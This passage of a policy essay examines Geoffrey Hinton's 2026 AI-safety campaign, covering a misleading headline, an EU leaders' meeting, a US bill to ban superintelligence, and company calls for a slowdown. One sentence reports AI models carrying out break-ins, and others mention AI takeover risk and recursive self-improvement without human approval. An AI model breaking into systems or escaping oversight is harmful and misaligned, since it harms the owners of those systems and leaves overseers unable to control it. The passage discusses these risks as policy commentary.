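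Other headlines were less careful. The Danish newspaper B.T. announced that a Nobel-winning professor was warning that AI will kill us in three years. In the article itself, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), Hinton instead said he had been telling people that AI would become smarter than them, perhaps within ten years. He then heard at Paul Christiano's lectures in Toronto that it might happen within 18 months, which he found frightening.

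Hinton's figure was ten years, the 18 months came from Christiano, and both referred to AI overtaking people, not to anyone's death. The three years in the headline may also come from Christiano, who had said in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within that time. Hinton doesn't appear to have predicted that everyone will be dead by 2029. Even in 2024, when he said he personally put the existential threat above 50%, he gave no date. The headline is unfair to him and could hurt his campaign, because if 2029 passes safely, people who remember the headline will think he was wrong.

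The leaders responded mostly by talking about money. According to Mercer (2026), in *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin*, António Costa, who chaired the meeting, said Europe would need substantial new funding to catch up with its competitors, and pointed to a competitiveness fund in the next long-term EU budget. The leaders also discussed cybersecurity, children's rights, jobs and the wider safety of AI. "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed," Costa said afterwards. He promised they would return to AI at a meeting in Alden Biesen, Belgium, on 5 February 2027.

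Mercer's account mentions no new rule on testing and no position on superintelligence. Either would have been surprising. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes the format as a setting for open political discussion, and the leaders had also added Ukraine to the programme after American envoys arrived in Dublin to see the Ukrainian president. The February meeting will be a fairer test of whether Hinton persuaded anybody.

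The spending plans could still help his cause. The European Commission hopes to raise €20 billion for its huge new data centres, Stanciuc reported, well over a hundred times what Hinton said Britain had spent on its safety group. Safety researchers outside the big companies badly need chips. Governments could help by reserving even a small part of the new computing power for them, though nobody appears to have promised this.

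### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI, along with systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

It isn't clear whether Hinton supports the bill. He has signed a statement with the same central aim, appeared in public with Sanders, and briefed senators in the month the bill came out, but none of these is an endorsement of the bill itself. The bill's general pause on advanced AI goes further than the statement he signed in 2025 and is closer to the 2023 letter he refused to sign.

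The list of precursors is the cleverest part of the bill and the easiest to attack. A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, because nobody could prove that a company had broken it until a superintelligence existed. Banning precursors avoids this problem. But today's models already show some of the abilities people worry about, and the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress could avoid outlawing useful products by listing only extreme traits, but then the law might come too late.

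Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Hinton said in November that such self-improvement was near. Lawmakers would still have to decide where it begins, because programmers already use AI to write parts of the software that trains new models. A workable rule might forbid companies from letting an AI system design and train its successor without people approving each stage. Inspectors would then have to check that people were actually reviewing the work before approving it.

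An American law would also bind only projects under American jurisdiction. That was Hinton's objection to a pause in 2023, and supporters of the bill need an answer to it. Their best answer is probably that the United States could more credibly ask China to restrain its companies after restraining its own.

### When the companies ask to slow down

By the autumn of 2026 some of the companies were making similar requests. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) reported that a resignation at Anthropic and a series of break-ins by AI models had pushed the industry's biggest names to demand safeguards in September. By 1 December OpenAI wanted limits on how powerful superintelligence can become, and Anthropic wanted frontier development to be paced with safety measures, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

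The 2025 statement Hinton signed goes further than what either company asked for. It would keep companies from starting to build superintelligence until people outside them were satisfied. By contrast, a limit on the power of superintelligence implies that somebody will build it, and pacing implies that development continues.

Hinton nevertheless told Channel 4 News in November that he was pleased Anthropic was warning about its own technology. He can welcome the warning without trusting the company to act on it. He had told the Canadian senators that companies motivated by short-term profits won't put safety first, and the senator who questioned him next said that Anthropic had loosened some of its core safety principles only days earlier.

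Sceptics suspect that the calls serve the companies' interests, and they have a point about pacing. If a competitor is six months behind the leader and everyone develops at half speed, the competitor needs a year to reach the leader's present level, so the leader has twice as long to sell the better product. A fixed limit would shrink the lead, because the leader has to stop there while the others catch up. So the charge of self-interest fits Anthropic's proposal better than OpenAI's, unless OpenAI means a limit so high that it wouldn't matter for years.

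The reply is that a slowdown would also cost the leaders a lot, since they would earn less from new models while still paying for their data centres. A sincerely worried company also can't do much alone, because its competitors would overtake it, so it should ask for rules that bind everyone. A sincere company and a cynical one might therefore say the same thing in public. It would be easier to tell them apart if Congress proposed a binding law with outside inspectors and real penalties, and each company had to say whether it supported the law.

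Hinton has no models to sell, so his support gives the companies' warnings some credibility. It also lets critics accuse him of helping the companies with their publicity.

### The case against slowing down

Hinton himself often argues that AI could bring large benefits. He told Canadian senators that AI would provide highly intelligent assistants and raise productivity in almost every industry, and that it would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if people shared the benefits equally. He also thinks health care can use nearly everything AI has to offer.

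Delay therefore costs lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in twenty, each year's delay would cost 3 million lives. Set against a world population of 8 billion, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than:

3 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.04%

That is a tiny reduction compared with the risks Hinton talks about, and the calculation leaves out future generations. But a delay wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk, however large it is. If researchers learn nothing useful in the extra year, or a less careful country takes the lead, the reduction might be zero and the 3 million deaths would achieve nothing. People who agree with Hinton about the danger can still oppose a pause for this reason.

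A ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice fewer benefits than a general pause, because hospitals could keep the AI they have and companies could go on improving specialised tools for designing drugs. But if a superintelligence could cure diseases that lesser systems can't, the ban would block those cures.

The other objection is that nobody could enforce a ban. In the early years this is probably too pessimistic, because the largest projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. It becomes more convincing with time. If training algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient every year, as Hinton and his co-authors estimated in 2023, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need far fewer in three years:

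100,000 / 2.5³ = 6,400

Better chips would reduce the number further. An inspector who can easily find 100,000 chips might miss 6,400 spread over several ordinary-looking data centres. A ban could therefore give researchers some years to work out how to control a superintelligence, but is unlikely to last permanently.
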